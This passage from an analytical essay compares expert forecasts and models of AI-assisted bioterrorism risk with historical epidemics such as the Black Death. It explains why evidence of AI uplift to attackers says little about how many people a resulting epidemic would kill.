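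Their answers to a hypothetical question fit this explanation. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it, they would put the chance of an outbreak at 0.7 per cent. A fivefold rise in beginners' success would roughly double the estimated chance. Their median forecasts for beginners with AI were lower, at 7 per cent success in a 2026 trial and 11 per cent in 2030.

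Estimates also varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times higher. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, perhaps because the evidence helped or because people were reluctant to stand out.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model instead of a survey. It considers what might happen if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make certain viruses by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan attacks. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. If the average epidemic is equally deadly before and after the change, we can work out the death toll that these figures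 imply:

12,000 ÷ (1% − 0.15%) = about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic

### How the scenarios compare with the Black Death

The next table compares these scenarios with the Black Death and with the 2022 tournament's question about engineered pathogens, which was not specifically about AI. It shows modern deaths as a share of a world population of 8.1 billion.

| Event or scenario | Deaths and global share | Cause | Warning and detection | Medical response | Evidence behind the number |
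|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 21–68 million; 5–17.5% | Natural spread of plague | News from travellers; nobody knew about bacteria | No effective treatment | Tax, church and estate records for parts of Europe; much weaker evidence elsewhere |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Over 100,000; 0.0012% | Human-caused epidemic | Forecasters made their own assumptions | Forecasters made their own assumptions | A threshold in a question, not an estimated toll |
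| Parry and colleagues | At least 100,000, or $1 trillion in damage; 0.0012% | Accidental or deliberate release | Forecasters made their own assumptions | Forecasters made their own assumptions | A threshold in a question, not an estimated toll |
| GovAI | About 1.4 million; 0.017% | Attack by one person | Present-day monitoring | Present-day medicine | Implied by a model based on past cases and expert judgement |
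| 2022 tournament | Over 810 million; 10% | Engineered pathogen | Forecasters made their own assumptions | Forecasters made their own assumptions | A threshold in a question, not an estimated toll |

The thresholds in the two surveys about AI are about 8,000 times lower than 10 per cent of humanity. COVID-19's death toll was roughly 270 times those thresholds, and the average epidemic in GovAI's model would kill only about a twentieth as many people as COVID-19 did. An event of that size would be a terrible crime or accident but would not resemble the Black Death. A newspaper reader told that experts expect AI to multiply the risk of a "human-caused epidemic" by five could easily imagine something far larger than the experts had in mind.

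A threshold is a minimum, so the surveys do include larger epidemics. To see how often an epidemic that passes the lower threshold might also pass the higher one, we can use the power law for past epidemics, with the value of *α* (0.62) that Cirillo and Taleb's results imply:

(100,000 ÷ 810 million)^0.62 = about 0.4%

On that assumption, about one such epidemic in 265 would kill a tenth of humanity. If the yearly risk of the smaller event were 0.3 per cent, the yearly risk of the larger one would be about 1 in 90,000. At 1.5 per cent, it would be about 1 in 18,000. These figures are illustrative, because the curve describes natural epidemics, including ones from before modern medicine, and nobody knows whether deliberate epidemics would follow it.

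Forecasters seem to expect a yearly risk higher than 1 in 90,000. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe between the tournament and 2100 would be about 0.09 per cent. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of one from an engineered pathogen at 0.8 per cent, and the specialists put it at 3 per cent, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Both groups may expect attacks to become more common later in the century, or engineered epidemics to be enormous more often than natural ones have been. The specialists expected fewer attacks with over 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, which is hard to reconcile with their higher estimate for catastrophes unless they thought a large attack would probably be very large.

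### Why uplift says little about the death toll

A simple formula separates the questions that the evidence can answer:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt causes an epidemic × average deaths per epidemic

Trials with beginners provide evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds. Anthropic's disclosure provides a little evidence about who is doing worrying research, which might eventually help estimate the number of attempts. Neither measures how many people a resulting epidemic would kill. Suppose there is one attempt a year, each has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, and an epidemic kills a million people on average. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. If AI makes success five times as likely, the expected toll rises to 10,000, but each epidemic still kills a million people on average, or about 0.012 per cent of humanity.

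For this reason, even a trial that found very large uplift would show only that more people could cause an epidemic of some kind, not that a pandemic on the scale of the Black Death was likely. The death toll would depend on the disease, how quickly health services noticed it, and what they could do about it.

AI could affect the death toll as well as the chance of an attack. Design tools might someday make the worst possible epidemic deadlier, which is why some specialists find the AI-designed viruses so worrying. But the virus that Bengio and colleagues describe cannot infect people, so it gives no basis for estimating human deaths. Jetelina expects AI to also help scientists understand a new virus and develop vaccines and treatments sooner, though this would save many lives only if factories and hospitals kept working during the epidemic.
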